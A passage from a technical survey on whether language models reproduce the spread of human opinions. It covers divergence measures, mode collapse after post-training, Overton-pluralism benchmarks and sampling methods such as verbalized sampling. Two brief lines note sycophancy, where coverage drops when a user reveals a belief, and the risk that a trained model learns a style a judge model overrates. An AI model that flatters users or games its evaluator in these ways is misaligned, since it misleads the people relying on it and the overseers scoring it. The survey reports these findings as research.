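If the target is 70/20/10 and the model's distribution is 70/30/0, the last term is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which is infinite because the model assigns no probability to an answer that one person in ten gives. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives only 0.12, because such answers then contribute nothing. A KL figure therefore can't be interpreted unless the researcher also reports the direction.

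KL divergence suits cases where the model's exact probabilities are available, and cases where ruling out a real answer should count as a severe failure. It works badly when probabilities are estimated from repeated runs, because a rare answer that happens not to appear makes KL infinite, even if the model would have given it in the next batch.

Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JS, avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, M:

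$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_{\text{target}} \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_{\text{model}} \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{target}} + P_{\text{model}})$$

M gives some probability to every answer in either distribution, so JS is always finite. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1. It also penalizes a missing answer more heavily than TV does. Against the 70/20/10 target, distributions of 70/30/0 and 60/30/10 both have a TV of 0.1, but their JS values are 0.057 and 0.010. Some researchers report the square root of JS, which would be 0.24 for the first distribution, so Wu and Bodhwani ask that reports state the version and logarithm used.

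KL, JS and TV don't depend on the order of the answers. This matters for scales such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and for the car-free streets example, where B lies between A and C. If the target is 50/30/20, a model that answers 30/50/20 and one that answers 30/30/40 both have a TV of 0.2. But the first has moved a fifth of its answers from A to the compromise, B, while the second has moved them to the opposite position, C.

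Wasserstein distance captures the difference. It is the least amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For K answers in order, it is

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{target}}(k) \right|$$

where F(k) is the total probability of the first k answers. For the target, F is 0.5 after A and 0.8 after B. The model that answers 30/50/20 has 0.3 and 0.8, so W is 0.2. The one that answers 30/30/40 has 0.3 and 0.6, so W is 0.4. Researchers often divide by K − 1, the largest possible distance, which here gives 0.1 and 0.2.

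| Measure | Best suited to | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| TV | Unordered answers, such as political parties | Treats all wrong answers alike |
| KL | Exact probabilities | Infinite if the model rules out a real answer |
| JS | Unordered answers when missing ones matter | Less intuitive units |
| Wasserstein | Ordered answers | Assumes that all steps are equally large |

Whichever measure the pollster chooses, the score needs a baseline. Liu and colleagues scored one model's stated percentages with a measure based on Wasserstein distance, without asking the model to imitate any country. Mongolia was the second-best match of 66 countries and regions, although the model had been trained on virtually no Mongolian text. The two matched because Mongolians' answers and the model's were both spread almost evenly over the options. For the 50/30/20 target, equal shares give a TV of 0.17, so a model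 that scores 0.17 has shown no knowledge of the residents.

### Correcting for sampling noise

Even a model that samples perfectly will rarely give exactly 50 As, 30 Bs and 20 Cs in 100 runs. As in a survey, the standard error of an answer's share is √(p(1 − p)/n), with p now the target probability and n the number of runs. Ignoring the sign, the average error is about 0.8 times that. TV adds up the errors and halves the total, so a perfect sampler can expect

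$$\text{expected TV} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.8 \times \sum_y \sqrt{\frac{p_y(1-p_y)}{n}}$$

With 100 runs, the standard errors for A, B and C are 0.050, 0.046 and 0.040, which gives an expected TV of about 0.054. With 500 runs, the expected TV falls to 0.024. The approximation is poor for rare answers, so Arabi and colleagues instead draw many simulated batches from the target and average their TVs.

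Excess TV is the measured TV minus this expected value. A measured TV of 0.09 means an excess of 0.036 after 100 runs but 0.066 after 500. The correction also lets researchers compare questions with different numbers of options, since a perfect sampler's expected TV rises with the number of options.

Excess TV is a biased estimate of the true distance, though. A model that always gives A has no sampling noise, so its TV is exactly 0.5 in every batch, and subtracting 0.054 would make it look slightly closer to the target than it is. The correction is most useful for models close to the target, where noise makes up much of the measured distance.

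A reasonable pass rule for the street question would be an excess TV of at most 0.03 over 500 runs, which allows a measured TV of up to 0.054. A perfect sampler would fail this test about 2% of the time, and a model with a true TV of 0.1 would pass at most about 2% of the time. With only 100 runs and the same limit on excess TV, a perfect sampler would fail about 15% of the time. Setting a tolerance far below the survey's own sampling error would be pointless.

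### Two errors that a low score can hide

Wu and Bodhwani use the 70/20/10 example to show that a model can have a small total variation distance (TV) from its target and still omit a view entirely. A 70/30/0 distribution is only 0.1 from the target, but it leaves out the opinion of one person in ten. A researcher who tested a questionnaire on a model with this distribution would never see how those people respond.

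The pass rule therefore needs a second condition, such as requiring every answer held by at least 5% of people to appear at least half as often as it should. An answer with a 5% target should appear about 25 times in 500 runs, so a model that gives it fewer than 13 times would fail. Without this condition, a model could omit the answer and still have a measured TV of only 0.05.

In Wu and Bodhwani's other example, errors in two groups cancel out. A city has equal numbers of cyclists and drivers, and 80% of cyclists and 20% of drivers want more car-free streets. A model simulates the reverse, with 20% of cyclists and 80% of drivers in favor. Overall support is 50% in both the city and the simulation, so the aggregate TV is 0, but the TV within each group is 0.6.

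The pollster can find such errors only by running the model separately for each group. Averaging the groups' scores can still hide one very poor result, so the report should also list the worst group's score separately. But testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a perfect sampler has a 2% chance of failing the test for each of 20 groups, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing for at least one. Running the model again for any group that fails will usually show whether the failure was due to chance.

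A model can also match each group closely and still misrepresent the gap between them. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. A model that gives 50% for both erases the difference, while one that gives 70% and 30% doubles it. Both models have a TV of only 0.1 in each group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking for such flattening and caricature, especially in comparisons between countries.

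### Sorting long answers into positions

A model's answers are easy to count when they are single letters, but if it writes a paragraph about car-free streets, someone has to decide whether the paragraph supports A, B or C. Ahnert and colleagues tested a two-step method in which a model answers freely and then classifies its own answer as one of the survey options. In their tests, changing the answer scale affected the results about as much as it did when the model had to choose an option directly.

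Open questions have no list of options. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* describes one way to handle this for short answers. The researchers had the model generate 100 words per question, grouped those with similar meanings, such as "umbrella" and "parasol", and calculated each group's share. They also tried calculating the model's probabilities for only the answers on the survey's list. This is simpler, but it ignores everything else the model might produce, and the untrained model assigned probabilities close to zero to all the listed answers.

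Sorting errors can make a good model look bad. Suppose a model matches 50/30/20 exactly, but the classifier overlooks the exemptions in a quarter of the B responses and counts them as A. The measured split would be 57.5/22.5/20, a TV of 0.075, and the model would probably fail the test. The pollster should have people label a sample of responses from each category and check which mistakes the classifier makes. An overall error rate isn't enough, because it doesn't distinguish errors that cancel each other out from errors that skew the measured split.

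Stories may not have a fixed set of positions. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) instead compares a model's outputs with individual human responses. This comparison can reveal events or relationships that people write about but models leave out.

### Scoring Overton pluralism

For Overton pluralism, the evaluator has to judge which positions each response includes. Wu and Bodhwani define two scores. Coverage is the share of people's reasonable views that the response includes. Validity is the share of views in the response that people hold (unlike the validity of creative outputs discussed earlier). If people's reasonable views on car-free streets are A, B and C, a response that presents all three plus seven positions nobody holds has 100% coverage but 30% validity. Without a validity score, a model could raise its score simply by listing more positions.

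*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OvertonBench, which measures coverage by asking people whether they feel represented. Each of 1,208 Americans answered three of 60 questions. For each question, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well responses from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if its group rates the response at least 4 on average.

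The basic score counts all viewpoints equally, and a second version weights them by how many people hold them. In an example about gun control, participants fell into six groups by viewpoint, ranging from a few percent of participants to 61%. A response that covered only the largest group's viewpoint and one held by 5% would get a basic score of 0.33 and a weighted score of 0.66.

The eight models, which newer ones have since replaced, scored between 0.35 and 0.42 on the basic version after adjustment for question difficulty, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, every model except DeepSeek V3 scored below 0.52, the score a response would get for covering only the most common viewpoint on each question.

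These scores probably exaggerate how much the models leave out. Each question had about 60 participants, often split among seven or more viewpoints, so many groups are tiny. On a question about diversity programs, one of the four viewpoints had a single participant (1.7%). A rating of 4 is also a demanding threshold, since someone may think a response describes their view fairly and still rate it 3 because it gives other views equal space. OvertonBench has no validity score, so it does not penalize a response for including positions that nobody holds.

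Repeating the study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings. Its predictions for the 15 political questions were off by an average of 0.66 points, only slightly better than averaging a person's ratings of the other models' responses, which was off by 0.70. Model rankings based on its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the human rankings, but the researchers replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. The largest error was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 0.23 to 0.33, moving it from seventh place to second.

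*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) already uses a judge model in this way to evaluate models trained to present a wider range of views. A human check is especially important there, because a model may learn during training to write in a style that the judge overrates.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) takes views from long discussions, splits people's responses into separate claims, and tests how many of those claims a model's response covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, which is another sign of the sycophancy described earlier.

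### Whether country and language cues help

Researchers who want a model to answer like people in a particular country often mention the country in the prompt or translate the question. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested these methods on 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. They compared four prompts: the question in the local language, the same question with a statement that the user is from the country, an instruction to answer as if from the country, and a request to predict how someone from there would answer.

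The distance measure is Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers and total variation distance for the others. The table gives the average reduction in the distance between a model's answers and those of the matching population, compared with asking the plain question in English. Negative numbers mean the model's answers moved further away.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
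|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict a person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Changing the language moved the answers by an average of 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it left three of the four models slightly further from the right population overall. A change in the answers therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has adapted to local opinion. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country prompts. Even with that prompt, GPT-5.4's average distance fell only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270.

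The gains were largest on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways, and smaller or negative on trust in institutions and democracy. Prediction helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. It helped little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and moved Qwen's answers further from all three populations. Refusals also affect the comparison, since Gemini had the highest score for predictions but gave usable answers to only 79.0% of the questions, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4.

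A more basic limitation is that the study collected only one response for each combination of question, country, prompt and model (21,008 in total). Wedgwood and colleagues therefore compared each single answer with a whole population's distribution, which can make a perfect sampler look worse than a model that always gives the same answer. If people's answers to an ordered question split 50/30/20 across A, B and C, a model that always answers A has a Wasserstein distance of 0.35 (after dividing by K − 1), while a perfect sampler's single answers average 0.41. The results are good evidence about whether a cue moves a model's typical answer toward the center of a country's opinion, but researchers would have to run each prompt many times to find out whether the cue also produces the right mix of answers.

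## Why ordinary training narrows a model's answers

GPT-4o could state a 50/30/20 split almost exactly, yet it gave the same answer in about 98% of runs when researchers asked it to draw from that split. Much of this mismatch comes from post-training. A base model has only learned to predict text, which pushes its probabilities towards the proportions in its data, whereas training on a reward doesn't have this effect.

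### Prediction and reward

In next-word prediction, the model receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next in a real text. Suppose a share d_y of texts answer a question with y, and the model gives that answer a probability of p_y. The average penalty is

$$L = -\sum_y d_y \ln p_y$$

If the texts split 50/30/20 among three answers, a model with the same probabilities has an average penalty of 1.03, the lowest possible. The penalty rises to 1.26 at 80/10/10 and 2.31 at 98/1/1, because the texts still often contain the answers the model considers unlikely, and each one adds a large penalty.

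Sorensen and colleagues expect a base model to give each answer about as often as internet users do. They note that repeated training on the same text can distort the proportions, as can clues in the surrounding text. The people who write about a subject online may also differ from the public.

Experiments with small models confirm that the match is imperfect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained 10,000 small models on samples from an artificial language whose true proportions were known. Models that started with spread-out probabilities were too varied when trained on very little data, but most of the others were too concentrated.

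Reward training aims for the highest average reward, which a model gets by giving only top-scoring answers. If several answers tie for the top score, any mixture of them does equally well. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that ties are normal when a program marks answers right or wrong. A model that always repeats one correct answer then earns as much reward as one that varies among all the correct answers.

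### What the penalty for drifting does

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the base model in the simplest case. Training then aims to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability for answer y, r(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL term and combining the two sums gives

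$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators do not add up to one, so we divide them by their sum, Z, to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term of J is now fixed, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best possible model therefore multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(r/β) and normalizes. In effect, a developer who chooses a reward and a β also chooses a target distribution, usually without examining it.

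Suppose a base model gives A and B equally often, and 60% of people prefer A. Developers usually fit a reward model so that the share of people who prefer A equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). For a share of 60%, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The optimal ratio of A to B is then 1.5^(1/β):

| β | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
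| 0.01 | Almost 100% | About 2 in a billion billion |

At β = 1 the model matches people's preferences, but only because the base model was evenly split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the penalty passes on the base model's bias even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. In its example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, but the trained model favors apples by 90 to 10. By the formula above, this would happen at β = 1 if the base model chose apples about 79% of the time.

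*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but in the last row of the table B's is so low that the people who prefer B are barely represented.

### A target that is already narrow

Researchers disagree about why reward training narrows models so much. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to the target distribution, π*. On their account, a model can end up with one answer even when training works perfectly.

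They identify two problems with the target. First, it turns small differences in reward into huge differences in probability. At β = 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Second, when two answers have the same reward, the ratio stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. If a base model used the river, thief, candle and glacier metaphors 70/15/10/5 and all four earned the same reward, the optimal trained model would still use them in those proportions.

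*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. Training minimizes KL(π‖π*), where π is the model's distribution and π* is the target. This divergence increases little when the model leaves out an answer that the target includes, so a model that cannot fit the whole target may concentrate on one part of it. KL(π*‖π) penalizes omissions heavily, but using it requires samples from the target, which are hard to get.

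GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the direction of the penalty does not reliably help, because the reversed penalty produces a different target that can be just as concentrated. The two papers partly discuss different distances: the distance from the trained model to the base model, which appears in the penalty, and the distance from the trained model to the target. A developer could reverse the first without getting the benefit of reversing the second.

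### A small lead that grows

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how training proceeds rather than where it should end. They consider a model that raises its average reward in tiny steps, with no sampling noise. If p_i is the current probability of answer i, and its advantage a_i is its reward minus the current average reward, then

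$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and wrong answers the other 30%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. The average reward is therefore 0.7, and A and B each have an advantage of 0.3. Each answer's expected update is proportional to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.12 for A and 0.09 for B. A's lead therefore grows even though the two answers are equally good, and the further ahead A gets, the larger its updates are relative to B's. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one answer is inevitable.

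The drift depends on wrong answers, because if every answer earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would not change. The drift slows as wrong answers become rare, although it never stops in this idealized setting.

d'Aliberti and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for tasks where a program checks the answer, and add that a rare solution seldom appears among the responses that training draws on, so training seldom reinforces it. They compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, before and after reward training with three methods on five kinds of task. The variety of its correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On programming problems, the number it solved in more than one way dropped from 73 out of 128 to as few as 22.

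Running a model more times recovers few of the missing solutions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol 512 times on each of a set of programming problems, it found on average between one and four of the several hundred solutions to each problem.

### Limits on what a model can represent

Using right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman derives a more encouraging target. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the base model with the wrong answers removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions, which would be 57% A and 43% B in the last example.

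A real language model usually can't reach this target, because it always leaves some probability on wrong answers and the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) also produce its answers to every other request. Training therefore has to settle on one of many imperfect models, and when β is small, accuracy counts far more than proportions in determining which one.

Dymetman illustrates this with five answers, of which the first three are correct. The ideal model would give those three 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. One candidate model stays close to those proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of runs. Their total variation distances from the ideal are 0.07 and 0.54. When β is below about 0.06, the second candidate scores higher because its five extra points of accuracy outweigh its larger penalty. Dymetman supports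 the argument with a toy experiment, so it is unknown how much of the narrowing in large models the argument explains.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

The last explanation is that the people whose preferences train the reward model may be biased towards typical text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Jiayi Zhang and others that identifies this bias as a root cause of mode collapse. If raters like familiar wording for its own sake, the reward will favor the answers the base model already produces most often.

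The formula for π* shows how a slight preference of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose raters think the four metaphors are equally good apart from familiarity, which adds a bonus of γ ln π_base(y) to the reward. The best model then raises each base probability to the power 1 + γ/β. If γ is only as large as β, every base probability is squared, and the 70/15/10/5 split becomes about 93/4/2/0.5.

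### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations make different predictions for the model that gives A 40% of the time, B 30% and wrong answers 30%:

| Explanation | Result after training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | A 57%, B 43% | Equal rewards preserve the base ratio |
| Training dynamics | A close to 100% | The early lead feeds on itself |
| Limits on representation | Mostly A or mostly B | The model settles on whichever it can give most reliably |
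| Taste for familiar text | A 64%, B 36% if γ = β | A earns a bonus for being common |

The first two rows conflict most directly. Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds even with a KL penalty, as long as the objective remains the expected reward. But adding the penalty changes that objective, and the new optimum keeps A and B in their base ratio. The target explanation therefore describes equally rewarded answers better when the penalty is substantial and training runs to completion. The dynamics matter more when developers weaken or drop the penalty, as some recent methods do.

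Experiments on Olmo 3 suggest that collapse is less inevitable than Sinha and colleagues' idealized model implies. Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much each version's responses to the same request differed in meaning. Versions made by training the base model directly with rewards, with no KL penalty, kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety. However, they answered only 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems correctly, compared with 93% for the fully trained reasoning version, and some of the variety they kept came from making different mistakes.

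None of the four explanations covers the demonstration stage, which uses no reward, yet the reasoning version lost most of its variety there. Its variety fell by 62% when it trained on examples written by just two other models. Training on demonstrations is next-word prediction again, so the model may have learned to reproduce the narrow range of writing in those examples. Another version, trained on more varied examples, was only 38% below the base model after this stage but lost another 23 points in preference training. Both versions ended with a little over a third of the original variety.

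### Before and after post-training

The first direct comparisons used opinion surveys. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared several base models with their post-trained versions on GlobalOpinionQA. For Llama 2 7B, the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) from US opinion rose from 0.43 before post-training to 0.56 after. Gemma 7B went from 0.36 to 0.52, while GPT-3 barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42. Sorensen and colleagues called this evidence initial. The models are now old, and the base versions weren't close to public opinion either.

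Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the change more directly by telling models which proportions to produce. They used five targets, including a fair coin and a 70/30 split, and ran each request 200 times. For OLMo-2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, the average TV distance from the targets grew at every stage:

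| Stage completed | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| Demonstrations | 0.321 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.411 |
| Rewards for checked answers | 0.442 |

A perfect sampler would score about 0.04 by chance, so the base model already performed poorly. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Their base versions scored about 0.20, and their assistant versions scored 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54, respectively. Mistral's public description mentions only training on demonstrations, which is further evidence that rewards are not the only cause.

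These comparisons are imperfect because the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the assistants' prompts included only the instruction. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test with identical prompts. They calculated how a model's weights changed between the base version and the assistant, then added different amounts of that change to the base version. For Qwen2.5, the average TV was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125%. Further training alone doesn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, without instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model.

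OLMo-2's training stages build on each other, so the results don't show how much each stage would narrow the model's answers on its own. The results also differ from those for Olmo 3, where the final reward stage slightly increased the variety of the reasoning version's answers. The two studies measured different things, but they give little support to the idea that the same stage always causes the narrowing.

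### Why stating a distribution is easier than sampling from it

When a model describes a distribution over answers A, B and C by writing "50%, 30%, 20%", it is giving a single correct answer. It can assign each of those numbers a probability close to 1, and training on single best answers helps it do so. To sample from the distribution, the model must instead assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to A, B and C when it answers. The surrounding software then draws an answer at random using whatever probabilities the model gives. Ordinary post-training grades one response at a time, so it doesn't measure whether those probabilities are right.

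When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, A's token score exceeded B's by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely. A 70/30 split requires a gap of 0.85. Narrowing the gap that far would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available was 2. Without the instruction the gap was 6.5, so asking for a mixture made A even more likely relative to B.

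The model also had trouble picking random numbers. It chose 42 in 78% of runs when asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of runs when the range was 1 to 10. With 42 ruled out, it chose 37 in 52% of runs. Step-by-step instructions for sampling fail because the model has to pick a random number at some point, and that number is predictable too.

Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one draw at a time, including feedback on its past errors and 20 sample draws. The best had an average TV of 0.43, compared with 0.52 for a plain request. Asking for a list of draws or for the percentages lowered the average TV to 0.03. The ability to describe a distribution seems to predate post-training, since the base version of Llama 3.1 8B could also write reasonably accurate lists. Arabi and colleagues' results suggest that very small models may lack this ability.

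### Simulated survey respondents

The same gap lies behind the OpinionQA results described earlier, in which GPT-4o's stated percentages came much closer to real opinion than the answers of simulated people did. The stated percentages were closer even on the 25 questions (out of 100) where they were least accurate, with an average TV of 0.34 compared with 0.49 for the simulated answers. This suggests that stating percentages doesn't work only on topics the model has learned well. Across all 100 questions, the two methods' errors were almost entirely unrelated.

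Jang and colleagues recommend asking the model for percentages when a researcher needs only overall shares. When a study needs an answer from each simulated person, they suggest varying the prompt by randomly choosing, for each call, one of four orders for the options, one of three phrasings for the question and one of three positions for the description of the person. This reduced the average TV from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced it much less, and changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words did not reduce it at all.

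Shuffling the options can improve the score even of a model that ignores their content, so Jang and colleagues looked for signs of real knowledge. With varied prompts, the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans correlated more closely with the real gaps (0.68 instead of 0.57). In two smaller models, the pooled answers were also closer to the percentages the model stated than to an even split. The added variation therefore carries some information about people, but a TV of 0.36 means that over a third of the answers are misplaced.

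### Frontier models

More capable models still have this problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models and several others. One task was a larger version of the warehouse game described earlier. On each run, the model had to guard one of four servers, choosing all of them equally often, against an attacker who learns its pattern of choices. Perfect random choice limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. Against three recent Gemini models, the attacker's best strategy would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, because each model had at least one server that it almost never guarded.

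Post-training seems to narrow a model's answers further. Asked for a random digit, the base version of Olmo 3 gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the reasoning version gave 3 a probability of 69%. The preferred answer can also depend on the prompt, and it changed when Gu and colleagues reordered the options "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire". Temperatures as high as 10 did not fix the sampling and produced more answers in the wrong format.

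*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports similar results across 11 models and 15 distributions. When each draw was a separate request, 10 of the models failed every test. Writing 1,000 draws in a single response helped only modestly, with a median pass rate of 13%.

Supplying the randomness in the prompt does work. If the prompt includes a random number between 0 and 1, the model only has to convert it into an answer, for example A below 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8 and C above that. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters (weights) did this reliably for simple distributions. Letting a model run code can fail. In Gu and colleagues' tests, each run started the random number generator from the same state and so got the same result, until they told the model to set the starting point from the current time.

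This works well for dice and patrols, where the proportions are known. It is less useful for a simulated resident, because the model must first have accurate proportions for that person's answers. It is also less useful for a story, because there is no list of options to choose from.

### How much of the narrowing is useful

A base model's variety includes nonsense, errors and replies that ignore the question, and nobody should want those back. Lake and colleagues found that most of what Llama 2's chat version left out was unhelpful. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the narrowing this accounts for. They compared the loss of variety across all of a model's answers with the loss among its correct answers, which removing errors cannot explain:

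| Type of task | Share of the narrowing that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise formatting instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic programming problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems from HumanEval | Under 10% |

So quality control explains nearly all of the narrowing on one programming test but very little of it on formatting. Even the programming figure may be too high, since the reasoning version's correct HumanEval solutions were very similar on a separate measure of program structure.

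A model that loses variety among its correct answers gains less from a common way to improve accuracy, which is to run the model many times and take the most frequent answer. With 16 runs, this raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy on grade-school math by 24 points, but the reasoning version's by only 0.4. The reasoning version had little room to improve, since it was already right 93% of the time. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate.

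Among 16 stories written for the same prompt, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 after full post-training. But an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, so trading variety for quality looks better to someone who reads only one story.

Lost variety is hardest to assess on contested questions, which have no answer key to show which losses are improvements. On requests from PRISM, many of which concern values, the variety of the reasoning version's answers fell by 78%. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't identify which perspectives disappeared. A model that switched from one-sided replies to a balanced overview would also score as less varied, and Lake and colleagues observed this switch in Llama 2. Some of the 78% drop could therefore reflect a gain in Overton pluralism.

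That defense doesn't help a pollster, who needs one-sided answers in the right proportions. Dymetman's ideal model suggests a fairer standard: remove the bad answers and leave the rest in their original ratio. Suppose a base model answers the question about car-free streets with 45% A, 27% B, 18% C and 10% nonsense. Removing only the nonsense would give 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. If post-training instead gives 90% A, 8% B and 2% C, it has also removed most of the B and C answers.

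## Prompting and training a model to match its target

The easiest way to get answers in the right proportions is to leave the model unchanged and make the random choice outside it. Writing prompts that help the model make the choice itself takes a little more work. Training takes the most work and can damage other abilities, so a developer needs a good reason for it, such as that the model estimates people's opinions badly or that others will use it without special software.

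### Letting software draw the answer

In the simplest method, the model states a percentage for each answer and an ordinary program draws an answer from those percentages. If a survey already gives the percentages, the program can use those instead. Any error beyond sampling noise comes from the percentages. Those that models state are usually closer to real opinion than the answers they give when simulating individuals. The method takes only one request per question.

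It can also produce longer answers. If the program draws B (expand with exemptions) for a simulated resident, the model can write a paragraph arguing for exemptions. This is steerable pluralism, which ordinary assistants handle fairly well.

Drawing the answer to each question separately can produce combinations of views that no real resident holds. Suppose half of a city's residents support both car-free streets and higher parking fees, and the other half oppose both. If the program draws the two answers independently, only 25% of simulated residents will support both, and half will support one and oppose the other. When the pollster has individual survey responses, the program can avoid this by drawing a respondent and using all of that person's answers.

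None of this helps with a lighthouse story, because the program has no list of stories to draw from.

### Verbalized sampling

For open-ended requests, *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write several responses at once, five in the standard prompt, and give each a probability. Software then picks one of them. The prompt can also limit the responses to unusual ones, such as those with a probability below 10%.

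The idea comes from their explanation of mode collapse, described in the previous section, that raters prefer familiar text. To test this, they used a dataset in which people had rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness ratings and calculated how probable each response was under a base model. They then used the helpfulness ratings to estimate γ, the size of the bonus for familiarity in that section. Without any bias, γ would be zero; the estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, though, so part of this effect may be a preference that raters are right to have.

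If training pushes a model towards the most typical reply to any request, what the request asks for matters a great deal. The most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied list. In one test, researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten attempts, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text (a KL divergence of 0.12). A population's opinions are a different target, and matching one target well doesn't imply matching the other.

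People who compared pairs of outputs found more variety with this method. They rated each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that asking for probabilities helps much. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% when a prompt asked it to list up to 100 answers, and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model's coverage was 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them. A plain list is therefore the better first thing to try.

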